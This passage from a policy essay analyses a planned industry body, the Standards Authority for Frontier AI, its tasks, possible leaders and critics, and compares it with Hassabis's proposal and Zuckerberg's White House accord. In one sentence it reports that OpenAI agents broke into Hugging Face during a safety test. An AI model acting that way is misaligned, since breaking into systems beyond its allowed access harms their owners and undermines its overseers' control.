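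Senior officials had met almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), so the proposal did not fail for lack of attention. The administration finished the voluntary scheme from the June order, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Hess reports that officials were also considering a ban on Chinese open models, and that Nvidia and other technology companies opposed the ban.

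The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李. This was a large retreat from the July plan, and it gave the three companies a reason to go ahead without waiting for a federal partner.

### The September talks

When Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Agence France-Presse traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal in a report that The Straits Times published as *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

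If Lehane was right that the work had been going on for several weeks, it began around August, when the executive order was in trouble. Amodei's essay made the talks harder to keep quiet but didn't start them.

Public worry about AI was rising too. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out.

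The Straits Times reported that Trump dismissed warnings of this kind as "hoaxes". Huang called them "irresponsible" at a conference in Los Angeles, where Trump phoned him on stage. The labs had little reason to expect the president to agree soon to supervise a body meant to address dangers he had dismissed.

### What SAFA would do

On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In the account 李 gives of that report, SAFA would have four main tasks:

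- support testing by third parties before developers release their models;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- decide who is qualified to audit a lab.

The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a report from a Hong Kong business newspaper.

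Two of these tasks go beyond the July essay. Hassabis didn't propose licensing outside auditors, and he barely mentioned problems found after release. Common rules on incidents would require labs to report what went wrong and when.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted more tests in addition to CAISI's. Others might reasonably ask why a lab should go through two sets of tests for the same danger.

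Like the Standards Body, SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out at first is odd, because open-weight models are the hardest to fix after release. The choice is easier to understand politically, since a voluntary body can only start with companies that want to join, and Zuckerberg had been arguing against a regulator a month earlier.

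### Who might run it

The working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names that 李 lists for the leadership are:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy;
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden;
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state;
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.

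The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

Neither Hassabis nor the Turing Award winners he had suggested for the board are among the reported names. The list is closer to what Thomas recommended in April: people with political skill who can manage a difficult organisation. It includes former officials from both parties, which would help SAFA if it later needed support from Congress.

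The scientific candidates are highly qualified, but both would have conflicts of interest. METR already has evaluators inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so Barnes could be advising on the rules for accrediting METR and its competitors. Christiano helps oversee OpenAI through its foundation, so he would probably not count as independent under a rule like FINRA's for public governors. Barnes could step back from decisions about auditors, and Christiano could leave the foundation's board, but SAFA would need to write rules on such conflicts before it appointed anyone.

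### SAFA and the July essay compared

| | Hassabis's Standards Body | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Yes | None planned |
| Board | Independent experts and open-source representatives; an independent majority, he told Axios | Make-up not reported; candidates for the top posts under discussion |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Which models count | Those that reach scores on the body's benchmarks | Those that meet SAFA's standards for a frontier model |
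| Testing | Its own tests, with help from federal agencies and the National Labs | Support for third-party tests; its own tests undecided |
| Power to block a model | None at first; later, exclusion from the American market | Voluntary standards; enforcement powers not set out |
| Slowdown | Could coordinate one | Not among the reported tasks |
| International reach | Foreign models sold in the US; a hope of shared standards | None reported |

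The missing detail on funding matters, because any of SAFA's three planners could threaten to leave and no law would make it keep paying.

SAFA would also lack the National Labs' classified knowledge. It could send AI labs to CAISI for the national security tests, but then it would contribute least to testing for the most serious dangers.

Leaving out a slowdown was probably wise, since all three companies were already defendants in the *Buist* lawsuit. But a body planned by three competitors would have trouble showing the balance of interests it needs for antitrust protection under the 2004 law, unless it included others early.

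In the imaginary Larkfield AI example, the company's new model turns out on day 12 to help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Under SAFA, an accredited tester might find the problem, and Larkfield might have promised to report it, but the company could still release the model on day 30. Larkfield could also release it in the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, though a federal agency would supervise the body and could ask what it had found. Under SAFA, officials might learn of the result only if someone chose to tell them.

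### A first stage, or something else?

SAFA could reasonably be seen as the first stage of Hassabis's plan, since he too wanted to start with voluntary testing and industry money. The White House had asked the companies to agree on standards first, which leaves room for the government to get involved later. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, SAFA's standards for auditors could be ready for the independent verification organisations the bill relies on.

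But Hassabis wanted more than an industry group. In his essay, he proposes federal oversight from the beginning, not just after the tests become compulsory, as the main protection against capture by the labs. Unlike FINRA and INPO, SAFA would have no federal agency backing it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have already founded a nonprofit industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies share information with governments and others. According to 李, SAFA's planners want a body that has more power to carry out its standards and could take part directly in testing. If SAFA ends up without its own tests or penalties, it will be hard to distinguish from the Forum.

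SAFA is therefore better described as a different institution that could become a first stage of Hassabis's plan. A promise in its charter to accept a federal supervisor when one exists would be good evidence that the founders want to reach that plan, as would an independent majority on the board or a duty to publish results. A charter that left membership, funding and disclosure to the three companies would suggest that the founders had settled for self-regulation.

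### Critics and replies

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote on 13 September that the dispute was "over who writes them, who gets to participate". He wrote this before SAFA's name or tasks were known, and his company competes with all three labs. His complaint still applies to the later plan, which would give those labs the most say in what counts as a frontier model. 李 reports that people in the industry also worried that developers of open models might have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

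A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different objection, that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public concern without solving the problem. This is a fair warning about a body whose powers nobody has described. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea of labs policing themselves, according to Stan.

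The labs' best reply is that they asked for a federal body first and the administration couldn't agree to one. They have also kept asking for public rules. In early September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in Europe for industry standards alongside government oversight. Sam Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day after 21 countries and the European Union had asked for international oversight of frontier AI. These requests answer the charge that the labs simply want to keep governments out. They do much less to answer Gomez, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit it better than they suit its rivals. Opening the working group to Cohere and a few developers of open models would be a more convincing reply.

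### Zuckerberg's accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, the White House backed another approach. At a lunch with technology executives, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Zuckerberg had drafted, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Huang helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

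Companies that sign the accord promise four layers of safety controls, including internal controls, independent audits and oversight by the company's own board, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalties or timetable. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos came to the lunch. Nadella had praised Hassabis's proposal in July, so it is unclear why Microsoft joined neither SAFA's working group nor the accord.

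The accord's one advantage over SAFA is that it includes Meta, but it requires much less of companies. Nobody outside a company would check whether its board had done its job, and a company could hire a lenient auditor and call the audit independent. SAFA could partly fix this by accrediting auditors, if the other signatories agreed to use them. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do.

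The accord may also have made a federal version of Hassabis's plan less likely for now, because Trump can point to an agreement that the industry wrote and most of the large labs accepted. However, Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could in principle supervise SAFA, but it may not be set up soon. On the morning of the lunch, Gold reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (2026) that appointing an AI chief and a task force did not clearly rank among the White House's priorities.

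### Since September

The detailed reports on SAFA all date from late September. No launch, charter, appointment, or decision to delay or abandon SAFA seems to have become public by early December. The lack of news is weak evidence either way, because the companies were planning in private and had given themselves until early 2027.

Some of the work SAFA was meant to organise has begun without it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave embedded evaluators access in October and November, each on its own terms. A common standard would settle which of these arrangements counts as independent. The longer the labs keep separate terms, the more each will have to give up to agree on a standard.

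Hassabis also seems to want more than SAFA, judging by his call in Dublin for an international body. SAFA could still open by his year-end target, but without the federal oversight he asked for.
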